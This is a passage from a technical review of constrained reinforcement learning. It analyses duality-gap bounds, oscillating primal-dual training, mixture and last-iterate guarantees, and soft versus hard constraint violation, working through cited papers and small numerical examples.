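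$$P^\star\ \ge\ D_\theta^\star\ \ge\ P^\star-(B_0+\|\lambda\|_1B)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $D_\theta^\star$ is the dual value for the network policies and the multipliers are optimal for a slightly tighter limit. With B₀ = B = 1, $\|\lambda\|_1$ = 5, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 6. Total reward can be as high as 100, so this looks like a small price.

However, the printed bound is wrong by a factor of 1/(1−γ). $P^\star$ and $D_\theta^\star$ are discounted totals, which are 1/(1−γ) times the averages under the occupancy measure. Paternain and colleagues include this factor when they introduce the occupancy measure, but leave it out in the proof of the network bound. The correct loss term is

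$$(B_0+\|\lambda\|_1B)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With the same numbers, the bound is 600 on a scale of 100, so it gives no information. Lowering it to 6 would require the networks to approximate every policy to within 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

A simple example confirms that the printed bound can fail. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves, and a built-in exploration rate makes every network policy leave with a probability of at least 0.005 per step. These networks can approximate every policy to within ε = 0.01, because the probabilities of staying and leaving are each off by at most 0.005. If the constraint never matters, its multiplier is zero, and the printed bound allows a loss of at most 1. But the best network policy earns

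$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\times0.995}\approx66.9,$$

while an agent that never leaves earns 100. The paper on safe regions contains the same omission, and *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) also uses the rate ε/(1−γ), citing the 2019 paper.

Even the corrected bound concerns only the dual value. It does not limit the violation of any network policy, or show that a feasible one performs well. In the problem with two decisions, suppose that continuing in the first state costs 1 and the expected cost may be at most ½. The best policy is (½, 1), with a reward of ½. Now suppose the network can't tell the two states apart, so it continues with the same probability z in both. Its reward is z² and its cost is z, so the best feasible network has z = ½ and earns only ¼. The Lagrangian is

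$$z^2-\lambda\big(z-\tfrac12\big),$$

which is convex in z and therefore largest at z = 0 or z = 1. The dual value is ½, at λ = 1. It equals the optimum over all policies, as if the network had no limitations at all. But the best feasible network earns half as much, and it doesn't even maximize the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. The two networks that do are z = 0, which earns nothing, and z = 1, which exceeds the limit by ½.

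The theorem of Paternain and colleagues compares the best policy of any kind with the dual value for networks. *Model-Free Learning of Optimal Ergodic Policies in Wireless Systems* (2019) points this out and describes the gap between the best feasible network and the network dual as a nontrivial problem. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) states that this gap is zero if there is a Slater margin and the occupancy measures that the networks can produce, together with their limits, form a convex set. The network with a single probability z fails the convexity condition, because averaging the occupancy measures of z = 0 and z = 1 gives the occupancy measure of the policy (½, 1), which the network can't represent.

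Paternain and colleagues tested their theory on a small grid. An agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and the shorter route used a bridge that it had to avoid with 99% probability. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step elsewhere. When they maximized the Lagrangian exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap practically vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. In both cases the agent learned to use the safe bridge. They then made the policy treat groups of neighbouring squares as one state. Larger groups widened the gap, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

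The experiment supports the theory's predictions about the gap, but it is an easy test of constraint satisfaction. Always taking the safe bridge satisfies the constraint, and it is nearly optimal because the limit allows the agent to take the other bridge only 1% of the time. The agent therefore hardly needs to randomize, unlike in the one-state problem.

Paternain and colleagues also caution that the policies in common use are mostly not universal approximators. In continuous control, the network typically outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a policy can't, for example, choose with equal probability to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. With a normal distribution centred between the two, the most likely action is to drive straight into the obstacle. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it doesn't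 have this limitation. But to be ε-universal, it would have to be able to approximate every policy closely after every possible text, and no developer can check that.

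## Guarantees for the average of many policies

The optimal multiplier of a CMDP may not single out a feasible policy, so many convergence theorems are about the average over all the policies a training run produces. This average can meet the constraint even when no single policy does so at an acceptable reward.

### Why training keeps switching

In the earlier one-state problem, where the risky action costs 1 and the limit is 0.3, suppose each round of training finds a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian and then changes λ by 0.1 times the violation. While λ is below 1, the best policy always takes the risky action, so λ rises by 0.07 per round. When λ is above 1, the best policy never takes it, so λ falls by 0.03 per round.

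Starting from λ = 0, the first 15 rounds all produce the risky policy. After that, λ stays close to 1, and every ten rounds produce three risky policies and seven safe ones. After 1,000 rounds, 310 policies always take the risky action and 690 never do. The average cost is 0.31 and approaches 0.3 as training continues, but each policy has a cost of either 0 or 1.

Changing the policy gradually doesn't solve the problem. Lu and colleagues ran a gradient-based method on an equivalent problem for 1,000 rounds, and its policy oscillated too. The form of the Lagrangian explains why. If p is the probability of the risky action,

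$$L(p,\lambda)=0.3-(p-0.3)(\lambda-1),$$

so apart from a constant, the Lagrangian is a product of the two deviations from the solution, p = 0.3 and λ = 1.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, analyse games of this bilinear kind. In the simplest one, one player chooses x to maximize σxy and the other chooses y to minimize it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size α at the same time, the squared distance from the solution becomes

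$$(x+\alpha\sigma y)^2+(y-\alpha\sigma x)^2=(1+\alpha^2\sigma^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step rotates the point around the solution and multiplies its distance by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$. For ασ = 0.1 this factor is about 1.005, so the distance grows about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. In the one-state problem, p must stay between 0 and 1, and with α = 0.1 it ends up swinging between 0 and about 0.65. If the players take turns instead, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero.

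The average position approaches the solution if the steps are small enough. With 1,000 steps and ασ = 1/√1000, the last point is about 65% farther from the solution than the starting point, but the average of all the points is at most 8.4% as far away as the starting point.

Li and colleagues point out that developers of safe language models deploy the last model from training, which these average guarantees don't cover. They also use the bilinear game to argue that oscillation can persist when training penalizes drift from the starting model. The game doesn't support this, because it contains no such penalty. Adding a quadratic penalty on x makes the same updates converge if the steps are small enough.

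### The bound for a mixture policy

If a mixture policy picks one of the T policies from training uniformly at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends, its expected reward and cost are the averages over the T policies. A bound on these averages therefore also holds for the mixture.

The multiplier updates give the bound on the violation. Let $v_t=V_c^{\pi_t}-b$ be the violation of the policy in round t, negative if the policy has slack. The update makes $\lambda_{t+1}$ at least $\lambda_t+\eta v_t$. Adding this up from $\lambda_0=0$ gives

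$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}v_t\le\frac{\lambda_T}{\eta T}.$$

A persistent violation would therefore drive the multiplier up without limit, but the Slater margin prevents this. Suppose some policy has slack ζ, and rewards differ by at most R between policies. Since $\pi_t$ maximizes the Lagrangian, its Lagrangian value is at least that of the policy with slack, so $v_t\le R/\lambda_t-\zeta$. Once $\lambda_t$ exceeds R/ζ, the violation is negative and the multiplier falls. If $|v_t|\le B$ for every t, the multiplier never exceeds R/ζ + ηB.

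The bound on the reward comes from squaring the update:

$$\lambda_{t+1}^2\le\lambda_t^2+2\eta\lambda_tv_t+\eta^2B^2.$$

Summing over all rounds shows that the average of $\lambda_tv_t$ is at least −ηB²/2. The maximum of the Lagrangian is never below the constrained optimum $P^\star$, so $V_r^{\pi_t}\ge P^\star+\lambda_tv_t$. Together,

$$\frac1T\sum_tV_r^{\pi_t}\ge P^\star-\frac{\eta B^2}{2},\qquad \frac1T\sum_tv_t\le\frac{R}{\eta\zeta T}+\frac BT.$$

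With η = 1/√T, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√T. For the one-state run with η = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the formula bounds the average violation by 0.034, and the actual average is 0.01.

This proof needs an exact maximizer in every round. Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, prove a more general bound for any algorithm that keeps the multiplier between 0 and a cap U above the optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$. Leaving out errors in estimating rewards and costs, they show that

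$$\text{average violation}\le\frac{\mathcal R_p+(1-\gamma)\mathcal R_d}{(U-\lambda^\star)(1-\gamma)T}.$$

$\mathcal R_p$ and $\mathcal R_d$ are the regrets of the policy and multiplier updates. Each regret is how much better the best fixed choice would have done over the whole run. With standard gradient updates, both regrets grow like √T, so the average violation again shrinks like 1/√T.

The cap has to exceed $\lambda^\star$ because at $\lambda^\star$ extra reward can fully offset the penalty for a violation, as in the one-state problem. At a higher multiplier, the penalty is larger than the extra reward.

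The constants in the bound of Jain and colleagues are large. For γ = 0.99, ten actions and a Slater margin of 10, on a scale where total cost can reach 100, the bound guarantees an average violation of at most 1 only after about two billion rounds. An error of 0.01 in the estimated totals can add another 2.1 to the violation, no matter how long training lasts. Actual runs may do much better, since the bound covers the worst case.

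Other update rules have slower guaranteed convergence. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves a rate of 1/T^{1/4} for plain gradient steps on a table of action probabilities, so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. This theorem also requires an initial policy that earns at least as much as the constrained optimum.

### What deploying a mixture takes

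The developer has to store every policy produced during training. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 versions need 14 terabytes. As with randomized classifiers, a linear program can reduce the number of stored policies to one more than the number of constraints, but the system must still choose among them at random.

The result depends on how often the developer draws a policy. If the developer draws one policy from the one-state run and ships it, there is a 31% chance that the policy always takes the risky action, violating the limit by 0.7 for as long as it is in use. Drawing again for each episode brings the average over many episodes close to the limit, although about three in ten episodes still run under the risky policy. Drawing again at every step generally produces a different policy, which the theorem's averages don't cover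 because they assume that each drawn policy runs for the whole episode.

When there are few states, the developer can avoid the draw by averaging the occupancy measures of the T policies, which gives a single policy with exactly the mixture's expected reward and cost. In the one-state run, this policy takes the risky action 31% of the time. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not achieve this, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say that finding a compact form of the average policy is itself difficult. A developer could train one network to imitate the mixture, but the mixture theorem would not cover the imitation errors.

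### Soft and hard violation

An agent that learns while operating doesn't draw from a finished mixture. It runs each policy in turn, and people experience the violations of all of them. For policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ in K episodes, the literature uses two totals:

$$\text{soft}(K)=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K(V_c^{\pi_k}-b)\Big]_+,\qquad \text{hard}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Soft violation lets an episode with slack offset an episode with a violation, and hard violation counts only the violations.

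*Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) shows how much soft and hard violation can differ. If an agent alternates between policies with expected costs 1 below and 1 above the limit, its soft violation is zero after every pair of episodes, while its hard violation grows by 1 with every pair. Similarly, in the one-state run, soft violation is 10 after both 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, but hard violation rises from 217 to 2,107.

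In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) trace this cancellation to oscillation in the training method, not to a weakness in the proofs. They also explain that it matters for a drone or a car because being too cautious in the next episode does not make up for hitting a wall in this one.

A bound on hard violation is much more informative. If the total violation is at most W, no more than W/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. When W grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the share of such episodes goes to zero. Ghosh and colleagues prove a bound of this type, about $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, for episodes of H steps in problems whose rewards, costs and transitions are linear in d known features. With d = H = 10 and ten million episodes, the bound allows an average violation of 1 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms, when the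 largest possible cost per episode is 10. Their method searches for a suitable multiplier before each episode, and Müller and colleagues note that this search takes exponential time.

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) changes the multiplier update so that it adds up only positive estimated violations. This change alone would not be enough in the one-state problem, because λ would rise to 1.05 and stay there, and the best response would take the safe action forever and earn nothing.

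The size of a bound also depends on which policies it covers. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the policies their algorithm returns from the ones it executes, which sometimes try random actions to collect data. Over K episodes, their best bound on hard violation grows as √K for the returned policies and as K^{7/8} for the executed ones. For 10,000 episodes, these are 100 and about 3,200, ignoring constant factors.

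Papers define "soft" and "hard" differently. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) uses "soft" for the sum of positive violations, which Ghosh and colleagues call "hard", and uses "hard" only for meeting every constraint in every round.

### What "zero constraint violation" means

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) tightens each threshold by a small amount κ during training. κ is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, as is the remaining error, and is large enough to offset that error. The algorithm averages its table of occupancy measures over the run and returns the single policy that corresponds to the average, so there is no need to store or sample from a mixture of policies.

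Their theorem says that this policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[V_c^{\bar\pi}\big]\le b$$

for each constraint. The outer expectation is over the randomness of training, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy from any particular run is feasible. Suppose costs lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and 99 of every 100 runs yield a policy with a slack of 0.01, while the remaining run yields one with a violation of 0.9. The average over runs is still slightly below the limit. The theorem also doesn't cover violations during learning. It requires a simulator and a known lower bound on the Slater margin.

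Bai and colleagues tested the method on a queue with room for five customers. When they tightened the thresholds, the average constraint values over 200 training runs met the limits. They conclude that the algorithm does not violate any constraint, but the theorem concerns only an average over runs.

For algorithms that learn online, "zero violation" often means zero soft violation over all episodes. If an algorithm tightens the threshold by κ, its soft violation of the original limit over K episodes is κK less than its soft violation of the tightened limit. If the latter grows more slowly than K, κK eventually exceeds it, and the original limit is met over all episodes combined. *Triple-Q* (Wei et al., 2022) therefore guarantees zero violation only when the number of episodes is large enough. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) has a similar condition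 for environments that change over time.

In the one-state problem, tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.28 gives 290 risky policies in 1,000 rounds. The average cost is 0.29, so the soft violation of the original limit is zero. The hard violation is still 203, because each of the 290 policies exceeds the original limit by 0.7.

### Updating the multipliers during deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose using the switching. Their monitoring problem has three places, and the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer ones. From the centre it must move to one of the outer places, and from there it can stay or return to the centre. In each place, the best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability.

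No fixed weighting of the rewards makes this policy the only optimal one. Suppose time in the centre has weight 1. If both outer places have lower weights, the agent spends half its time in the centre, which leaves too little for the other two. If the larger outer weight is above 1, the agent stays in that place and never visits the other outer place. The wanted policy maximizes the weighted reward only when both outer weights equal 1, and then every other policy does too.

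Their remedy is to treat the multipliers as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy that takes the multipliers as an additional input and maximizes the Lagrangian for any multiplier values. After deployment, the agent measures its average cost over every $T_0$ steps and uses the result to keep updating the multipliers in the usual way.

The multiplier λ records past violations. In the one-state problem, an agent that uses it takes the risky action in three of every ten rounds once λ has reached 1. Unlike a policy drawn once from a mixture, this agent cannot keep taking the risky action forever.

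The theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues says that, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\le b,$$

and that the long-run expected reward per step is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. The constraint therefore holds for the actual sequence of states and actions, not only on average over a random draw. There are three numbered assumptions:

- **A1:** Some policy meets all constraints with slack.
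- **A2:** The difference between each cost and its threshold is at most B.
- **A3:** Given the current multipliers, the average cost over the next $T_0$ steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average cost.

Assumption A3 is the most doubtful in practice, because each new policy starts wherever the previous one left the agent. In the monitoring problem, an agent told to stay in one outer place may first have to cross from the other one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore also give a version of the theorem that doesn't need A3 but does require a suitable choice of $T_0$. The theorem also assumes that the trained policy maximizes the Lagrangian for every multiplier it encounters, which a neural network can only approximate.

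The guarantee gives no bound for any finite stretch of time. If the one-state agent starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.1, it takes the risky action 15 times in a row. With η = 0.01, the bound on the lost reward is ten times smaller, but the initial run lasts 143 rounds. Starting with a higher λ would avoid this run. The update also implies that the total violation over any stretch, counted in blocks of $T_0$ steps, is at most the rise in λ divided by η. A developer can check this bound as the agent runs, but the theorem does not limit how far λ may rise.

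In a larger experiment, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The researchers ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. They updated the multipliers after every step, which makes A3 especially hard to justify, so the result is encouraging evidence beyond what the theorem covers.

They also tried continuing ordinary primal-dual training during deployment in the three-place problem. After a multiplier crossed 1, the policy took roughly 8,000 more ten-step rollouts to switch, because it had to relearn its behaviour. The augmented policy can switch immediately, since it has already learned what to do at each multiplier, but it needs its costs measured throughout deployment. For a chat assistant, a scorer would have to check the answers given to real users, and the assistant would become more cautious only after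 the scorer had found too many harmful ones.

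## Guarantees for the final policy

A developer who deploys one policy needs a guarantee for that policy. Plain primal-dual training doesn't provide one, because its policies keep oscillating. Two changes to the algorithm, regularization and optimism, make the last iterate converge. Regularization gives the Lagrangian a unique solution, and optimism corrects the gradient steps.

### Regularization

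In the one-state problem, where the expected cost may be at most 0.3, every probability p of taking the risky action maximizes the Lagrangian at λ = 1. An entropy bonus breaks this tie by rewarding randomness. It adds $\tau\,[-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)]$ to the Lagrangian, where τ sets its weight. Each multiplier then has exactly one best policy:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp((\lambda-1)/\tau)}.$$

As λ rises, p now falls smoothly instead of jumping from 1 to 0. Only λ = 1 + 0.847τ gives p = 0.3, so a developer who finds this multiplier can compute the right policy from it.

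p is very sensitive to λ when τ is small. A multiplier that is 0.01 too low gives p = 0.54 when τ = 0.01, but only 0.32 when τ = 0.1. The multiplier also has to change more slowly when τ is small. With the earlier step size of 0.1 and the best policy in every round, training converges for τ = 0.1 but oscillates for τ = 0.01.

Many methods also add τλ²/2 to the Lagrangian, which pulls the multiplier λ toward zero and speeds up convergence. But λ then stops changing when p − 0.3 = τλ, so the final policy violates the constraint by τλ. For τ = 0.01, p ≈ 0.310, and for τ = 0.1, p ≈ 0.404.

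Ding and colleagues use both terms in their regularized method, which updates the policy and the multiplier once per round with the same step size η. The distance to the regularized solution shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\eta\tau}$ per round until it reaches order η/τ. With η proportional to ε⁴ and τ proportional to ε², every policy after about 1/ε⁶ rounds has a reward within ε of the optimum and a violation of at most ε, so training can stop at any later round. To keep the gradients bounded, the method gives each of the A actions a probability of at least ε/A. With ten actions and ε = 0.01, even a disastrous action has a probability of at least 0.1% in every state.

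Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, regularize only the multipliers, with weight ω. For a single constraint and the best multiplier for each policy, their problem is to minimize

$$J_0+\frac{1}{2\omega}\max\{J_1-b,\,0\}^2,$$

where J₀ is the negative of the expected reward and J₁ is the expected cost. This is a squared penalty on the violation. In the one-state problem, its minimum is at p = 0.3 + ω, so a smaller violation requires a steeper penalty, which slows training.

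### Optimism

Optimism does not shift the solution. An optimistic step assumes that the gradient will change by as much as it did in the previous step, and corrects for this in advance. In the earlier bilinear game with payoff σxy, the updates are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\sigma(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha\sigma(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

When ασ = 0.1, taking 1,000 optimistic steps reduces the distance from the solution to about 0.6% of its initial value, while plain steps increase it.

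The Lagrangian of a CMDP has this bilinear form when the variables are the occupancy measure and the multipliers. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses this to prove that the last iterate converges to a solution for step sizes between 0 and ½, but gives no convergence rate. Li, Ju and Shroff later applied optimism to language models.

The optimistic method of Ding and colleagues works directly with action probabilities, in which the Lagrangian is not concave. Each round takes a trial step using the previous gradient, then returns to the starting point and takes the actual step using the gradient at the trial policy. They prove that the squared distance to the solutions shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + C per round, so reaching an error of ε takes a number of rounds proportional to ln(1/ε). The theorem assumes that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often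 and that every state can be a starting state.

The guaranteed rate can be very slow because C can be extremely small. C depends on a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If that constant is 1, then for a problem with 20 states, four actions, a uniform starting distribution, γ = 0.9, a Slater margin of 1 and worst-case values for the other quantities, C is about 10⁻²⁵. The theorem then guarantees noticeable progress only after about 10²⁵ rounds. The method converges much faster in experiments.

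### From dual descent to a single loop

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues started from dual descent, which searches over multipliers. For each multiplier, an inner loop trains a policy that nearly maximizes the entropy-regularized Lagrangian. Because the exact maximizer is unique, its constraint violation gives the gradient of the dual function, which determines the next multiplier.

The inner loop uses natural policy gradient steps, which account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. The loop's error shrinks by a constant factor per step, so about ln(1/ε) steps are enough. In total, the method needs about 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Adding the quadratic term for the multipliers reduces this to 1/ε², because the effect of earlier errors then fades instead of accumulating.

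Lu and colleagues then show that one policy update per round is enough. If the multiplier changes slowly, so does the best policy for it, and a single update from the previous policy can stay close to the best one. This version needs about 1/ε⁵ evaluations. Starting with an accurate policy for the first multiplier lowers the number to 1/ε^3.5, because each update roughly squares the error when the policy is close to the best one. With K updates per round, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, which is 2.75 for two updates and approaches 2 as K grows.

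After the last round of this loop, the method fixes the multiplier and retrains from the initial policy, which takes about ln(1/ε) more steps. It returns this retrained policy rather than one from the loop, and the guarantee covers the retrained policy. Without the entropy bonus, retraining could return any policy in the one-state problem.

### Rates and coverage assumptions

In *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) combine both kinds of regularization with gradients estimated from samples. The table compares their result with the others. Its rates count policy-gradient evaluations and omit constants and logarithmic factors. A tabular policy has separate action probabilities for each state, and a log-linear policy computes them from fixed features.

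| Result | Policies | Constraints | Coverage assumption | Rate | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | Tabular | One | No | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | Tabular | One | Yes | ln(1/ε) | Depends on C |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Tabular | Several | No | Not given | – |
| Müller and colleagues | Tabular, fixed episode length | Several | No | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
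| Montenegro and colleagues, exact gradients | Tabular | Several | Yes | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |
| Lu and colleagues, inner loop | Tabular | Several | No | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop | Tabular | Several | No | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ |
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | Log-linear | One | Limited | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² |
| Montenegro and colleagues, estimated gradients | General | Several | Yes | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² |
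| Mondal and Aggarwal | General | One | No | 1/ε⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop | Log-linear | Several | No | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ |

At a thousand evaluations per second, 10⁷ evaluations take about three hours and 10²⁰ take about three billion years. But the constants can matter more than the exponents. The inner-loop method of Lu and colleagues has a rate of 1/ε², or 10⁴ at ε = 0.01. With one constraint, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, their theorem requires a multiplier step size of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The violation cannot exceed 100, so the multiplier rises by at most about 0.000002 per round and needs at least about half a million rounds to get from 0 to 1.

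The coverage assumption requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. Conversations with an assistant don't meet it, because they never start halfway through. A developer with a simulator could start training in random states, but the constraint would then limit the average cost over those artificial starts. Ding and colleagues' log-linear result only requires the training data to cover every combination of features that matters under the optimal policy. Lu and colleagues also list a coverage assumption for Ding and colleagues' regularized tabular method, but the theorem for that method assumes only a positive Slater margin.

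Müller and colleagues also bound the total violation while the agent learns. Their bound grows as K^(13/14) over K episodes. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore shrinks as K^(−1/14), and halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes.

### Policies with limited flexibility

The tabular theorems assume that training can adjust each state's action probabilities separately. For larger problems, the theorems require the policy class to have a small approximation error. A log-linear policy has the form

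$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,a'))},$$

where the features φ are fixed and training adjusts only θ. A neural network is log-linear if the developer freezes every layer except the last.

Each natural policy gradient step fits a linear model to the long-run values of the actions and uses the fitted coefficients to update the policy parameters $\theta$. With compatible features, the inputs to this model are the derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ with respect to $\theta$. The approximation error $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the error that remains after the best possible fit. Both Ding and colleagues and Mondal and Aggarwal measure this error on the states that the optimal policy visits, although training fits the model on data from the current policy.

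To reach an accuracy of ε, Lu and colleagues need $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ to be of order ε⁴, Mondal and Aggarwal need ε⁶, and Ding and colleagues need ε⁸. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier method from the same group as the October paper, which needs ε¹⁶. At ε = 0.1, these limits range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶, ignoring constants.

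The ε⁴ condition that Lu and colleagues present as an improvement is not directly comparable with the other two. Ding and colleagues, and Mondal and Aggarwal, limit the average squared error, so their conditions correspond to typical errors of order ε⁴ and ε³ respectively. Lu and colleagues limit the absolute error for every state-action pair, and in that respect their condition is stricter. The errors must be this small because the analysis magnifies them. In the October method, an error of size e in the fitted values can cause a violation of order e/ε³, a thousandfold increase at ε = 0.1.

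Lu and colleagues avoid coverage assumptions by fitting the values on a fixed set of state-action pairs that represents all the features. For d features, the set needs at most d(d+1)/2 pairs, or about 500,000 for d = 1,000. The remaining error can be about √d times larger than $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$. The agent must also be able to estimate values at each of these pairs, which is difficult without a simulator.

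For general policies, Mondal and Aggarwal also assume Fisher non-degeneracy. Let g(s, a) be the vector of derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ with respect to the parameters. The Fisher matrix must satisfy

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[g(s,a)\,g(s,a)^\top\big]\succeq\mu_F I$$

for some $\mu_F>0$, which means that a change of the parameters in any direction must noticeably change the action probabilities. In the one-state problem with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the Fisher matrix is the single number p(1 − p). It is 0.21 at p = 0.3 but only 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the condition becomes harder to meet as the agent learns to rule out an action. Montenegro and colleagues use the same condition to justify their assumption for general policies.

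Deep networks usually fail this condition. The last layer typically has one weight vector per action, and adding the same vector to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Fixing one action's weights removes this redundancy, but others remain. In a network of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the probabilities unchanged. In each case the Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. The October theorem doesn't assume Fisher non-degeneracy, but it does assume fixed features, which change when the whole network is trained.

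The approximation error is a further obstacle. When the developer doesn't know it, Mondal and Aggarwal suggest using an upper bound, and they cite one of order $m^{-1/8}$ for a two-layer network of width m. At ε = 0.1, their condition requires an error of 10⁻⁶, which under this bound would take a width of about 10⁴⁸, ignoring constants. Real networks may approximate the values far better, but the developer would have to establish this for every policy that training might produce.

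Montenegro and colleagues also assume that the Lagrangian for the chosen policy class has a saddle point, which implies a zero duality gap within that class. Their theorem doesn't cover the earlier network that cannot distinguish two states, because its duality gap is positive.

### Samples and feasibility

Ding and colleagues' tabular theorems and Lu and colleagues' main theorems use exact gradients, which require known transition probabilities. In Montenegro and colleagues' results, estimating the gradients worsens the rate from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁶ under the same assumption. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, extend regularized methods to agents that must explore while they learn. Their analysis separates errors due to the policy class from errors due to limited data.

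With sampled data, the final policy differs from one training run to the next. Mondal and Aggarwal bound the average violation over runs, but they count slack as negative violation, so runs that stay below the limit can offset a run that exceeds it. They leave a high-probability bound to future work. Montenegro and colleagues' bound is more useful for safety because it averages only the positive violations. If that average is at most 0.01, at most 10% of runs produce a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.1 or more.

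Montenegro and colleagues also present a version that learns a distribution over policy parameters and draws a policy from it. The "last iterate" in this version is the distribution, so the guarantee again covers an average over policies, not the single policy the developer draws and deploys.

Most of these theorems allow the final policy to violate the constraint by about ε. A developer can remove the violation by training with a stricter threshold. In the one-state problem with τ = 0.01, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.289 gives p ≈ 0.299, which satisfies the original constraint. But the developer must know how much to tighten the threshold, and in the formula of Montenegro and colleagues this depends on the unknown optimal multipliers. If the theorem bounds only a signed average over runs, tightening makes that average feasible, but individual policies may still violate the constraint.

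*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves a stronger result for a method whose safety margin shrinks during training. After about ε⁻⁴ ln(1/ε) iterations, the policy violates no constraints and its reward is within order ε of the optimum. At ε = 0.01, this is about 500 million iterations, ignoring constant factors.

### Experiments

Ding and colleagues compared their two methods, one regularized and one optimistic, with a plain primal-dual method and with PID Lagrangian, which adds control terms to damp the multiplier. The plain method oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. Both of their methods met the constraint at the end. The regularized method oscillated only at first, while the optimistic one hardly oscillated and ended with a slightly higher reward. PID Lagrangian was also stable, but its reward was far from optimal.

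The plain method oscillated on the problem equivalent to the one-state example, but the single-loop method of Lu and colleagues settled within 1,000 steps. They describe the result as zero violation, but they set both regularization weights to 0.01, and with those weights the method converges to p ≈ 0.310, which violates the constraint by about 0.01.

They also used two grid problems with 21 and 25 states, where their method converged faster than five earlier last-iterate methods and did not oscillate. For each method, they reported the best settings they found with a final violation of at most 0.001. This shows that good settings exist, but a developer would have to find them for each new problem. For the 25-state problem, the multiplier step sizes they tried were at least 500 times larger than their theorem allows, so the theorem doesn't explain the fast convergence there. Every state was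 equally likely to be the starting state, so the experiments did not test whether the method works without coverage.

Tran and colleagues likewise found that regularization reduced oscillations in a synthetic problem with linear structure. On a two-dimensional continuous control task with a cost limit of 0.2, Montenegro and colleagues' methods met the limit with fewer trajectories than two earlier primal-dual methods. They also trained a simulated swimming robot with constraints on risk measures such as CVaR. For the version that learns a distribution over parameters, these constraints led to lower costs than a constraint on average cost. Their convergence theorem does not generally cover such risk constraints, because the Lagrangian may no longer satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

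## Testing a finished model on fresh data

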